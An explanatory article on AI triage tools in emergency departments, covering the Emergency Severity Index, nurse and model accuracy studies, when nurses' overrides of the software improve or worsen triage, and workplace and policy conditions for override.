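# Human oversight of AI triage tools: nurse override, feedback and accuracy after deployment

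## What does an AI triage tool do, and where does the nurse come in?

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments depend on it because more people arrive than the staff can see at once, and a nurse usually does the sorting. An AI triage tool is software that uses the information the nurse has just collected to estimate how sick the patient is likely to turn out to be, then recommends a level of urgency. Most tools leave the final decision to the nurse, who can accept the recommendation or override it by choosing a different level. Most of the research comes from emergency departments, but the same problem arises wherever patients are waiting for a nurse, including on a messaging service that the non-profit Noora Health runs in India.

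### A few minutes at the front desk

In a few minutes, the nurse asks what is wrong, looks the patient over, measures heart rate, breathing, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen, and picks a triage level. Tina Vitale, who directs an emergency department in San Rafael, California, says in Kaiser Permanente's *Widely used triage method overestimates severity* that nurses are "often deciding while they look at a sea of other people presenting for care".

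In the United States, the levels nearly always come from the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. Emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised it in 1998. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use it.

The nurse first asks whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention right now. Someone in cardiac arrest does, and goes to level 1. The nurse then asks whether the situation is high-risk. A man with crushing chest pain who is still talking and breathing normally belongs in level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of "resource" (blood tests, a scan, fluids through a drip) the patient will use. A woman with belly pain who will probably need blood tests and a CT scan uses two, which makes her a level 3. Family Practice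 Notebook, a reference site for clinicians, gives a sore throat that needs a strep test as a typical level 4, with one resource, and an earache as a level 5, with none. Before assigning level 3, the nurse checks the patient's vital signs and should consider level 2 instead if they are bad. Tom Wade MD's *The Emergency Severity Index* lists the warning signs in version 4 of the scale for anyone over eight as a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or blood oxygen below 92%.

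The ESI therefore ranks the most urgent patients by danger and the rest by how much work they will need. It sets no maximum waiting time for any level, unlike the Canadian, Australasian and Manchester scales, but the level decides a patient's place in the queue. Patients in levels 1 and 2 see a doctor within minutes, and those in levels 4 and 5 often go to a separate fast-track area. Level 3 patients are the ones who wait, and they make up 50% to 70% of all patients, according to a 2023 article in ACEP Now, the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, written by developers of a triage tool.

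### What a wrong level costs

Researchers score triage decisions against a reference standard, such as the level an expert panel would choose or what later happened to the patient. Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the reference standard calls for, and over-triage means giving a more urgent one.

In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) compared the timing of care for under-triaged and correctly triaged patients. The study covered 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous conditions at 21 Californian hospitals. Among patients with bleeding around the brain, a blood-pressure drug was ordered after 118 minutes for those under-triaged and 85 minutes for those correctly triaged. Among patients with a tear in the aorta, those under-triaged had a chest scan ordered 9 minutes later and a heart-slowing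 drug 18 minutes later, and stayed in the department 64 minutes longer. Such delays matter because, on estimates the study cites, 0.5% to 2% of patients with the most dangerous form of aortic tear die for each hour after symptoms begin.

For major heart attacks, though, the difference was under a minute. These hospitals have a standing rule that triage nurses get a heart tracing fast for anyone who might be having one, whatever the level, so a wrong level did little harm. Under-triage seems to cost most where nothing else catches the patient. (The delays may not all be the fault of the level. A patient whose symptoms puzzled the nurse may well have puzzled the doctor too, and statistical adjustment for the vital signs and the main complaint removes only part of that.)

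Over-triage mostly harms other patients. When someone who belongs in fast track is sent to the main stream, they take up a bed that sicker patients then wait longer for. Brooks, in *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, also reports a worry that a high triage level biases the doctors who see the patient next towards more tests and more admissions. Nurses over-triage partly on purpose, to avoid missing someone sick. This is reasonable, but it means that any attempt to reduce either over-triage or under-triage is liable to increase the other.

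### How often nurses get it wrong

A tool's error rate means little without the error rate of nurses working alone. The largest study of nurses' error rate, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), examined 5,315,176 adult visits to Kaiser Permanente's 21 emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses wrote rules that used the electronic record to determine which triage level each patient should have had, based on the treatments and tests that followed. By those rules, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of patients, rating 3.3% as less urgent than they were and 28.9% as more urgent.

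The under-triage figure looks small because few patients are critically ill. Among patients who needed a critical intervention, nurses had put only 65.9% in levels 1 and 2. The rest included stroke patients in level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs, and patients in level 3 with septic shock (a collapse of blood pressure from infection) who needed a breathing tube. Under-triage rates also varied threefold between hospitals, and Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients after adjustment for other differences. Nurses triaged children less accurately than adults. In a companion study reported by MDedge, a medical news site, they triaged only 34.1% of children correctly.

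This test is harsh because it is based on the assumption that the nurse could have known at the front desk exactly what the patient would later need, and some patients get worse after triage. It also covers version 4 of the ESI, which version 5 replaced in 2023.

Newer estimates of nurses' accuracy are higher. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) pooled 27 studies with 510,777 patients and found that the scale identified about 82% of those who soon died or went to intensive care, though single studies ranged from 46% to 100%. The latest figure is from *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026), which analyzed 418,025 visits to one Boston hospital from 2011 to 2019. Of the patients who died or needed intensive care within a day, 12.4% had been in levels 3 to 5. Nguyen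 had to leave out visits with no recorded level, and a large share of those patients were critically ill, perhaps because staff rushed them straight to treatment.

The miss rates of one in three, one in five and one in eight differ largely because of the reference standard. The Kaiser Permanente team counted a long list of urgent treatments, including concentrated sugar solution for low blood sugar, which accounts for about 12,000 of the 57,794 under-triaged visits that they considered meaningful. The other two studies counted only death and intensive care. Wandl and colleagues say that no generally accepted reference standard for urgency exists. A developer's claim that a tool catches 80% of emergencies therefore doesn't show whether it beats nurses, unless both were tested on the same patients with the same standard.

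### One thousand patients

The figures in the 2023 Kaiser Permanente paper imply that about 31 of every 1,000 patients were critically ill.

| | Critically ill | Not critically ill | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse chose level 1 or 2 | 20 | 161 | 181 |
| Nurse chose level 3, 4 or 5 | 11 | 808 | 819 |
| All | 31 | 969 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of true emergencies that the nurse or tool flags. Here it is 20 out of 31, or roughly two-thirds. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are true emergencies, here 20 out of 181, or 11%. Low precision is normal when emergencies are rare, and it depends on the mix of patients as well as the skill of the nurse or tool. In Nguyen's data, levels 1 and 2 had a precision of 10.1% among adults under 65 and 20.2% among those aged 80 and over, largely because critical illness was about three times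 as common in the older group.

Overall accuracy is the share of all patients placed on the correct side of the line. The nurses placed 828 of 1,000 correctly, or 83%, which seems fine only if the 11 are overlooked.

A buyer who looks only at accuracy could choose a tool that misses more critically ill patients than the nurses do. A tool that puts every patient in levels 3 to 5 would be right about all 969 patients who are not critically ill, so its accuracy would be 97%, far better than the nurses', but its sensitivity would be zero. Another tool might flag 60 patients, 15 of them critically ill. Its accuracy would be 94% and its precision 25%, both well above the nurses' figures, but it would miss 16 of the 31 critically ill patients, while the nurses missed 11.

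The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the clinician's final decision matches the tool's recommendation. It doesn't use a reference standard, so even the useless tool would have an agreement rate of 100% if nurses accepted every recommendation.

Research papers also often report the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen patient who is not sick. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) reviewed eight studies published up to the end of 2024 and found values as high as 0.96. Most of those studies ran models on old records, and nurses had little part in them. Even with a good ranking, somebody has to decide how far down it the alarm should sound, and the number of missed patients depends on that decision.

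### From complaint to recommended level

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman walks in and says she feels weak and dizzy. Her heart rate is 104, she takes 22 breaths a minute, and her systolic blood pressure (the upper number) is 98. A nurse who expects her to need blood tests and a drip would start at level 3, then hesitate because two of her vital signs are in the range that suggests level 2.

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), some of whose authors work for the medical technology companies Danaher and Radiometer, describes how one such tool, TriageGO, would assess her. The nurse enters the usual information, and the software combines the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs and main complaint with the active medical problems on her record, such as kidney disease. A model trained on past visits to that hospital then estimates three risks: that she will die in hospital or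 need intensive care, that she will need emergency surgery, and that she will need to be admitted.

The software uses thresholds to turn those risks into a triage level. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model estimates her risk of death or intensive care at 7% and the hospital's threshold for level 2 is 5%. The software would recommend level 2. If the threshold were 10%, it would recommend level 3, 4 or 5, depending on her chance of admission. People set the threshold before she arrives, by judging how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one patient.

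Within seconds the nurse sees the recommended level and a short explanation of what drove it, such as the low blood pressure and kidney disease. The nurse then enters the same level or a different one, though hospitals may limit the choice. Jeremiah Hinson, an emergency physician at Johns Hopkins who helped design one such tool, told Brooks that most hospitals using it let nurses move only one level up or down from the recommendation. At those hospitals, a nurse who gets a recommendation of 4 for a patient who looks like a 2 can raise it only to 3.

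Other tools, such as KATE from the company Mednition, help nurses assign the ESI level itself. Some newer research systems use large language models that look up guidelines and past cases before they assign a level. A model that learns to copy the levels nurses gave in the past will also learn their mistakes, unless experts correct those levels first. Training on outcomes avoids this problem, though an outcome such as admission partly reflects how doctors and hospitals behave.

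### Where the nurse stands

The nurse's role can vary a lot even when the nurse makes the final decision. With TriageGO, the nurse gathers the information, then sees the tool's recommendation before choosing a triage level. This is quick, and the nurse has the recommendation when it could help. But nobody records what the nurse would have chosen without it. If 90% of final levels match the recommendations, we can't tell from that rate whether the tool matched the nurses' judgement or the nurses adopted the tool's.

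A hospital can instead have the nurse choose the triage level first and have the software alert the nurse only when its own estimate differs. This records the nurse's independent judgement and every disagreement. However, the alerts interrupt nurses, who are already interrupted often, and no alert appears when the nurse and the software make the same mistake.

In a third arrangement, the software sorts everyone and sends only flagged cases to a nurse. This saves the most time but limits which errors the nurse can catch. If the tool had the same error rates as the nurses in the table, a nurse would review 181 patients and could identify the 161 false alarms, but the 11 missed emergencies would be among the 819 patients no nurse reviewed. Protection against missed emergencies therefore depends almost entirely on the tool's sensitivity, however good the nurse is.

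Finally, a nurse or manager can audit decisions afterwards. Some departments without AI already do this. Chris Dellinger, president of the Emergency Nurses Association when Brooks interviewed her, pulls several charts a month and reviews them with her triage nurses. An audit comes too late to help the patient in the chart, but the auditor knows what happened to that patient, which the nurse doesn't yet know during triage. Hinson complains that nurses very rarely hear about it later, and he wants them to find out when a patient who got a level 4 was in intensive care soon afterwards.

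## Why should a nurse be able to overrule the tool?

In the Kaiser Permanente audit, nurses working without AI gave about a third of critically ill patients too low an urgency level, so it isn't obvious that nurses should be able to overrule software built to find those patients. Most arguments for letting them do so are claims about accuracy, which researchers can test. One argument is about responsibility, and it would still apply if overrides made triage slightly less accurate.

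### The case for override

The simplest argument is that the nurse has met the patient. TriageGO's inputs, as listed in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, have no field for recording that a man is grey and sweating, or that his wife has never seen him like this. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* gives the example of women whose heart trouble shows up as tiredness, nausea or jaw pain, which a model trained largely on men's symptoms can miss. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, worries about the woman who can only say that she feels "just off", because software may treat skill at describing an illness as a sign of its urgency. Nurses do seem able to judge how sick a patient is on first contact. Brabrand (2015), in *Admission to intensive care can be reliably predicted using only clinical judgment*, asked nurses and physicians at a Danish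 hospital in 2010 to estimate on first contact how likely each patient was to need intensive care, and concluded that their estimates were reliable.

But the patient's record also holds things that a nurse with three minutes may not look up. Basu points out that nurses in the Kaiser Permanente audit under-triaged patients on high-risk medications 30% more often, and patients who had recently been in intensive care 37% more often. Software connected to the record could consider both a patient's medications and any recent intensive care. It can also use some of what the nurse sees, if the nurse types it into a note and the model uses notes.

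People and software also make different mistakes, so each might catch some of the other's. *The accuracy of predicting hospital admission* compared how well emergency nurses and a simple warning score predicted which patients would be admitted. Nurses correctly identified 80.0% of the patients who were admitted, and the score identified 44.0%. Among patients who went home, the score was correct for 75.6% and the nurses for 63.0%. Part of that difference comes only from the threshold chosen for the score.

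For override to help, the nurse also has to recognize when to overrule the tool, because making different mistakes from it isn't enough. Suppose a nurse and a tool each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 32% of patients, and each will be right in half of those disagreements. Always picking the right answer when they disagree would raise accuracy to 96%, while picking by coin toss would leave it at 80%.

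The argument from bad inputs is harder to answer, because a better model doesn't repair a wrong reading. If a nurse types a heart rate of 38 as 83, the software will estimate the risk of a patient who doesn't exist. Some errors are built into the equipment. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen, read too high on darker skin, so a patient who is short of oxygen can look fine on the screen. A nurse who sees that patient struggling to breathe can disregard the number. Patients also change. A recommendation made at noon is about the patient at noon, and by one o'clock he may be slumped in his chair. (Nurses don't always provide the correction. *Nurse-led digital triage* also cites an analysis of 3.5 million emergency visits in which Black patients received less follow-up than White patients with identical oxygen readings.)

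The remaining argument is that a licensed person should answer for the decision. A patient harmed by a wrong triage level can ask a nurse to explain it, and an employer can retrain the nurse. Kim and colleagues list accountability for harmful AI recommendations among the ethical and legal problems that still need attention. Whoever is legally liable, it would be unfair to blame a nurse for a level the nurse had no power to change. But being able to change the level doesn't make the nurse's responsibility clear. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* found that nurses understood reasonably well what AI triage could do and how it could go wrong, but had only a vague idea of their responsibilities when using it.

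### When overriding raises accuracy

Whenever the nurse accepts the recommendation, the final level is the one the tool would have given anyway. Only the departures can make the nurse and tool together better or worse than the tool alone. If nurses depart from the tool in a share *d* of cases, then

change in accuracy = *d* × (share of those cases where the nurse is right − share where the tool is right).

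Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients and 200 departures, so that *d* is 0.2. At hospital A, the nurse is right in 90 of the 200 and the tool in 80, so the change is 0.2 × (0.45 − 0.40) = 0.01, or 10 more correct decisions per 1,000 patients. At hospital B, the nurse is right in 70 and the tool in 100, so the change is 0.2 × (0.35 − 0.50) = −0.03, or 30 fewer. In the other 30 departures at each hospital, both are wrong, which can happen on a five-level scale. If there were only two possible answers, one of them would always be right, and the nurse would have to be right in more than half of the departures to improve accuracy.

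The formula doesn't include the nurse's overall accuracy. A nurse who is less accurate than the tool across all patients can still improve the result by overriding it only in the right cases, and badly chosen overrides can make the result worse even when the nurse is more accurate overall.

Whether overrides improve triage depends as much on the tool's accuracy as on the nurse's. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared how often nurses and two chatbots, since succeeded by newer models, gave children the same triage level as a physician. Nurses matched the physician for 53.1% of children, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. If those nurses had been able to overrule the chatbots and had kept their own level at every disagreement, the final accuracy would have been the nurses' own. Assuming the physician's level is correct, overrides would have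 made triage 23 points less accurate than using ChatGPT 4o alone, but 6 points more accurate than using Grok 3 alone.

So far I have counted every correct decision equally, which is wrong for triage because a missed emergency does more harm than a false alarm. The table splits the departures at the two hospitals into those two kinds of error, again with invented numbers. It leaves out the 30 patients at each hospital whom both the nurse and the tool got wrong.

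| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse catches an emergency the tool missed | 3 | 8 |
| Nurse misses an emergency the tool caught | 5 | 2 |
| Nurse removes a false alarm | 87 | 62 |
| Nurse adds a false alarm | 75 | 98 |
| Change in correct decisions | +10 | −30 |
| Change in missed emergencies | +2 | −6 |
| Change in false alarms | −12 | +36 |

When nurses override the tool at hospital A, accuracy rises but they miss two more emergencies. Overrides at hospital B lower accuracy, but nurses miss six fewer emergencies, with six extra false alarms for each additional emergency they catch. Anyone who thinks a missed emergency is more than six times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the overrides at hospital B, even though they reduce accuracy.

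### What nurses did with older software

Nurses overruled triage software long before it used machine learning. The older programs mostly apply the fixed rules of a triage scale, and nurses in studies of these programs tended to behave more like those at hospital B.

Physician's Weekly summarizes a study of 229,744 patients at a Canadian emergency department where a computer proposed a level and the nurse could change it. Nurses changed 8.5% of the levels, mostly to more urgent ones. The researchers then looked at what happened to the patients whose level had changed. Those whom nurses had put in levels 4 and 5 had fewer deaths, intensive-care consultations and hospital admissions than those whom the computer had put there. This suggests that the nurses were pulling sick people out of the slow queue. (A patient whom the nurse moves up also sees a doctor sooner, which could itself affect what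 happens next.)

Dutch nurses who answer out-of-hours calls overruled their software far more often when the caller might be having a stroke. In *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, which covered 1,269 such patients, nurses changed the recommended urgency in 42.6% of cases. Half of the patients had had a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage in the brain that clears by itself. The software was poor to moderate at identifying them. The nurses' changes improved sensitivity modestly, with no clear increase in false alarms, though the final diagnosis was missing for a quarter of the calls.

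Overrides don't improve triage in every study. *Validation of a five-level triage system in pediatric trauma* found that changes by experienced nurses made triage levels better at predicting injured children's outcomes. But in *Performance of the Dutch Triage standard in managing fever in children*, nurses overruled 7.8% of urgency scores without significantly changing how well urgency tracked referral to a hospital specialist, perhaps because there was less to correct. Nurses can add more where the software performs badly, as it did with strokes, which is a reason to expect overrides to help less as the software improves.

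### Meehl's objection

The strongest case against letting nurses override the tool comes from research that predates this software. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts about a person in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines those facts according to how similar cases turned out. Meehl found that the formula usually did at least as well, and later research has mostly supported this finding. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl cites a review of 136 studies, no more than 5% of which favoured the clinician. Aegisdottir (2006) pooled 67 studies from 56 years of research and found statistical methods 13% more accurate in the most rigorous of them. However, the size of the advantage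 depended on the kind of prediction and on how much information the clinician and the formula each had, and the review was written for counselling psychologists, so we can infer little about triage from the 13% figure.

A formula might do better than a nurse because it gives the same answer to the same facts at any hour, whereas a tired nurse may not. It also weights each fact using thousands of outcomes, while most triage nurses, as Hinson complained, rarely find out what happened to their patients.

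The traditional argument for letting a nurse overrule the tool is that each patient is unique, but this only helps if the nurse can tell which patients are exceptions. The psychologist Gordon Allport made the same argument about young offenders. Even if 80% of those from broken homes reoffend, a particular offender doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so, because his own circumstances might make it nearly certain or nearly impossible. Allport was right, but a nurse who can't identify the exceptions and overrules the tool for some patients anyway will make more mistakes over a thousand patients than a nurse who follows it.

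Meehl did allow for exceptions, and his example has become the classic defence of override. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still rely on the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have been in the data.

Suppose a man with kidney failure arrives at triage and says he feels weak. His vital signs are normal, and the tool recommends level 3. Then he mentions that a flood closed his clinic and he hasn't had dialysis for a week. Without dialysis, potassium builds up in the blood and can stop the heart, so the nurse should move him to a more urgent level at once. His record lists kidney disease, but the tool has no field for missed dialysis.

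The broken leg is convincing because it is a definite fact that anyone can check and that nearly settles the question by itself. Much of what a nurse notices isn't like that. "He's putting it on" can feel just as certain as "he missed dialysis", but impressions like the first are also more open to prejudice. If nurses treat every strong impression as a broken leg, they will overrule the tool too often and be wrong more often than right when they do. The woman who feels "just off" is the hard case. Her words are weak evidence, and a nurse who moves up everyone who says them will raise many false alarms, but some of those patients will be very ill. Whether that is worth doing depends on how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency, which Meehl's comparison of accuracy doesn't settle.

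### The Mount Sinai study

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) examines a question close to Meehl's at six emergency departments in New York's Mount Sinai Health System. In September and October 2024, 574 triage nurses answered yes or no, at the end of each triage, to whether the patient would be admitted to hospital. The researchers compared the nurses' answers for 46,912 visits with the predictions of a model they had trained on more than a million earlier visits. The model gave a probability of admission, and the table shows its results at two cut-offs for counting that probability as a yes. Sensitivity and precision here refer to admissions, not emergencies.

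| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% | 52.2% |
| Model, yes at 30% or above | 85.4% | 70.8% | 60.6% |
| Model, yes at 50% or above | 86.7% | 45.3% | 77.1% |

With the 30% cut-off, the model did better than the nurses on all three measures. If the nurses had overruled it every time they disagreed, they would have made 38 more mistakes per 1,000 patients than the model alone. But accuracy makes both the model and the nurses look better than they were, because only 19% of patients were admitted. Predicting that no patient would be admitted would have been 80.6% accurate. With the 50% cut-off, the model had the highest accuracy in the table but missed more than half of the admissions.

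The researchers then added the nurse's answer as a vote alongside the model's, using the 50% cut-off. Accuracy was 86.2%, slightly below the 86.7% that the model scored without the nurse, so the predictions that the nurses' votes changed were wrong a little more often than they were right. Nover and colleagues wonder whether keeping a human in the loop is the right approach to predicting admissions. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* is softer, quoting the senior author, Robbie Freeman, as saying that the tool "isn't about replacing clinicians".

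This is good evidence for Meehl, who objected to experts combining facts in their heads but not to their collecting them. It is weaker evidence against override than it looks, because the model's inputs included the ESI level and notes that the nurse had just recorded. The ESI level was one of the three strongest single predictors. The "model alone" therefore already included a good deal of the nurse's judgement, and a hospital couldn't remove the nurse and expect the same 86.7%.

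Admission is also different from urgency. An old man with a broken hip will almost certainly be admitted but can safely wait a while for a doctor, while a woman with a severe allergic reaction may need adrenaline within minutes and be home by evening. The study didn't test triage levels or live overrides, because the nurses gave their answers without seeing the model's recommendation. The researchers also didn't record how sure the nurses were, so a guess counted as much in the vote as a near-certainty.

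### Overruling only when sure

An earlier study suggests that nurses predict admission much more accurately when they are certain. Cameron, Ireland and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting admission at triage*, asked nurses at one hospital to mark the chance of admission on a 100-millimetre line for 1,829 visits. They compared the marks with the Glasgow Admission Prediction Score, a simple score that a computer can calculate from triage data. Overall, the nurses and the score were about equally accurate, at 79.0% and 80.6%. When nurses were at least 95% certain that a patient would or would not be admitted, they were right 92.4% of the time. For the remaining visits, the score was more accurate than the nurses, at 75.1% against 68.9%.

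The researchers then tried a rule close to Meehl's exception, which was to follow the score unless the nurse was at least 95% certain. Accuracy rose to 82.5%, higher than for the nurses or the score alone. The published figures imply that nurses were that certain about roughly 43% of patients, and that the score was right about 88% of the time for those patients. The gain is then 0.43 × (0.924 − 0.88), or about two percentage points, which matches the result. Nurses who were no better than the score overall still improved on it because they overruled it only in a group of patients they judged more accurately than the score did.

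The same rule might gain less today, because the Glasgow score is much simpler than the Mount Sinai model and a better tool would leave fewer mistakes for a nurse who is certain to correct. Nurses also differ a great deal. *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong, Kanter-Eivin and colleagues, 2025) examined 134,891 yes-or-no predictions that nurses at one Ontario emergency department made as part of their ordinary work. The nurses' accuracy was 85.8%, slightly worse than always answering no, and they predicted only 36.6% of admissions. Among nurses with at least 50 predictions, the share of admissions predicted ranged from 0% to 100%. Some of that spread must be chance, since 50 typical patients would include only about seven admissions. Even so, if a hospital gives all its nurses the same power to override, some of them would probably be right in most of their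 disagreements with the tool and others would be wrong in most.

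## What makes an override usable at work?

A hospital can allow its nurses to override the tool and still leave them unable to do so in practice. On a busy evening, a nurse may think a patient is a level 2 when the screen shows level 4. If changing the level means finding a doctor first, or defending the change to a manager the next week, the nurse may well leave it alone, and the hospital will record that as agreement with the tool.

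In 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported on a case at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, where software warned that a cancer patient had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. His nurse, Melissa Beebe, was sure the warning was wrong. She was allowed to override it, but only with a doctor's approval, and she said she faced discipline if she turned out to be mistaken, so she followed the protocol and drew his blood. This is Beebe's own account, and she was also a representative of the California Nurses Association. The case took place on a ward, not at a triage desk.

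### What the nurse needs

Nurses first need time to override the tool. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, the interview study from two Shanghai hospitals, reports that one triage decision takes three to five minutes. Suppose a nurse sees 12 patients an hour, at five minutes each, and disagrees with the tool about one in five. If changing a level takes 20 seconds, the overrides take 48 seconds an hour. If each change needs a doctor's approval and getting it takes five minutes, they take 12 minutes, enough time to triage two more patients. A nurse with a full waiting room would then sensibly save overrides for the patients whose condition looks most alarming.

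Requiring approval also shifts the decision from the nurse to a superior, who usually hasn't seen the patient. Approval can be justified when the nurse is new to triage, but then the hospital should count the experienced colleague as the person deciding and give that colleague time to see the patient. A cap on how far the nurse can move the triage level, such as the one-level limit at most hospitals that use Hinson's tool, also restricts the nurse's authority, especially when the tool's level is far from the correct one.

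The nurse also needs information that the model didn't use, and needs to recognize that the model didn't use it. If the model has already used a patient's low blood pressure, a nurse who moves him up because of it is counting it twice, whereas a nurse who moves him up because he has missed a week of dialysis is adding a new fact. To tell the difference, the nurse has to know what goes into the model. The reasons on the screen help only partly, because they show what drove the recommendation, such as "low blood pressure, kidney disease", but not what the model left out. A hospital could fill that gap by teaching nurses the list of the tool's inputs, which would take a few minutes.

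The on-screen reason is still useful, for example because it lets a nurse catch a mistyped heart rate. One of the 18 nurses in the Shanghai interviews said that nurses weren't unwilling to trust AI, but that "we do not know what its judgment logic is". Others worried that complicated pages would add to the pressure at the desk. Eight of the 18 had never used such a system, so some of these concerns didn't come from experience. The nurse should be able to change the triage level in one or two taps, on the same screen that shows it.

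Lastly, the nurse must not expect punishment for a reasonable override. The prospect of worse shifts or a poor review would be enough to discourage most people. Even without that threat, overriding is riskier for the nurse, who can point to the software after following a wrong recommendation but has nobody to share the blame with after a wrong override. Some employers try to correct this, as UMass Memorial did when it promised not to punish overrides. But a hospital also has to be able to act when a nurse repeatedly sends sick people to the slow queue, and most of the legal arguments are about how to allow this while still protecting reasonable overrides.

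### A survey of nurses in Shanghai

Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, studied whether nurses felt safe disagreeing with a triage tool. Between June and August 2025, they invited all 196 eligible triage nurses at nine Shanghai emergency departments that were piloting the same software, which recommended a triage level that the nurse could accept, question or override. They analyzed 162 questionnaires, and every respondent had used the tool for at least three months.

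The nurses rated three statements on each topic, using a scale from 1 to 7. Psychological safety meant feeling able to use or question the recommendations, or report concerns about them, without being blamed. The other topics were how well the tool fitted the work, whether it gave understandable reasons, how risky it felt to use, the nurse's overall attitude to it, and whether the nurse intended to keep using it.

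Nurses who felt psychologically safer liked the tool more. A nurse who scored one standard deviation higher on psychological safety scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on attitude, with fit and understandable reasons held equal. The matching figures were 0.48 for fit and 0.39 for understandable reasons. Attitude was closely associated with the intention to keep using the tool (0.63). These results give no evidence that telling nurses they are free to disagree would turn them against the software.

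The researchers also expected that nurses who liked the tool but thought it risky would be less keen to use it. The link between attitude and intention was weaker among nurses who saw more risk (0.49, against 0.77 among those who saw less), but the uncertainty range for this effect included zero, and Jiang and colleagues treat it as tentative.

The survey was cross-sectional, meaning nurses were questioned only once, so it can't show whether feeling safe led them to like the tool or liking the tool led them to feel safer around it. Cheerful nurses may also have rated everything highly. The survey measured attitudes and intentions, but not how often nurses overrode the tool or whether they were right to, so it can't show that nurses who felt safe did so more often or more wisely.

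The researchers also compared hospitals and found that, although answers about psychological safety varied from nurse to nurse, nurses at the same hospital answered no more alike than nurses at different ones. If hospital policy had much influence on how safe nurses felt, some hospitals should have scored higher than others, unless all nine had similar policies, which is possible in a joint pilot. The survey therefore gives managers little reason to think a new policy would make their nurses feel safer, though no reason to think it wouldn't.

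### Design choices and their costs

A hospital can ask the nurse to enter a level before the software shows its own. This records the nurse's independent judgement and makes it the default, so the nurse can override the tool by doing nothing. If the tool's level were already filled in, doing nothing would mean accepting it.

Asking for the nurse's level before showing the tool's takes a few seconds for every patient, even when the two agree. At 15 seconds each, 12 patients an hour add up to three minutes. It also risks under-reliance, because a nurse who has committed to an answer may stick with it when the tool is right. That matters if the tool outperforms the nurses by as much as the Mount Sinai model did at predicting admissions. A hospital that mainly wants to measure independent judgement could ask for the nurse's level first for a random tenth of patients, which would take only 18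 seconds an hour.

Requiring a reason for each override makes it quicker to accept the tool's triage level than to change it, when the nurse should be choosing between the tool's level and their own on the merits. Busy nurses will also learn which reason on the menu is quickest to select, and a record that contains only "clinical judgement" doesn't explain why they overrode the tool.

On the other hand, a nurse who has to name a reason may notice that it is a poor one, such as "he's putting it on". A good reason, such as "missed dialysis for a week", is easy to write down. The requirement could therefore discourage the overrides Meehl worried about while barely slowing the broken-leg cases. It would be hardest on patients who seem "just off", unless the menu includes an option like "looks sicker than the numbers". A reasonable compromise is a one-tap menu that appears after the new level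 has taken effect, so that recording the reason doesn't delay care.

A third choice is to let nurses raise the urgency freely but require a second person to check any lowering. This could help at the invented hospital A from the previous section, where nurses removed 87 false alarms by lowering levels but missed five emergencies. Suppose a second nurse checks all 92 lowerings, stops four of the five dangerous ones, and approves 80 of the 87 correct ones.

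| Change per 1,000 patients, compared with the tool alone | Nurse free to raise and lower | Nurse can only raise | Second nurse checks lowerings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | +2 | −3 | −2 |
| False alarms | −12 | +75 | −5 |
| Second checks | 0 | 0 | 92 |

Banning nurses from lowering the tool's urgency ratings prevents the most missed emergencies, but the extra 75 patients near the front of the queue would delay others who are sicker. The second check provides most of the safety benefit without the crowding. At two minutes each, the checks would take about three hours per 1,000 patients, which a large department might manage but a small one with a single triage nurse at night could not.

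All this depends on the second nurse looking at the patient. A nurse who only glances at the screen will see the software's level 2 and a colleague's level 4, and will probably choose level 2 because it feels safer. The 87 false alarms would then stay in the main stream. The checker should also be a colleague who is already nearby. Requiring a manager's signature would bring back the approval requirement, and nurses would stop lowering levels even when they should.

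### The Right to Override Act

The *Right to Override Act*, a bill that Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate on 9 October 2025, covers most of the needs above. The Senate referred it to its health committee the same day. It lapses unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

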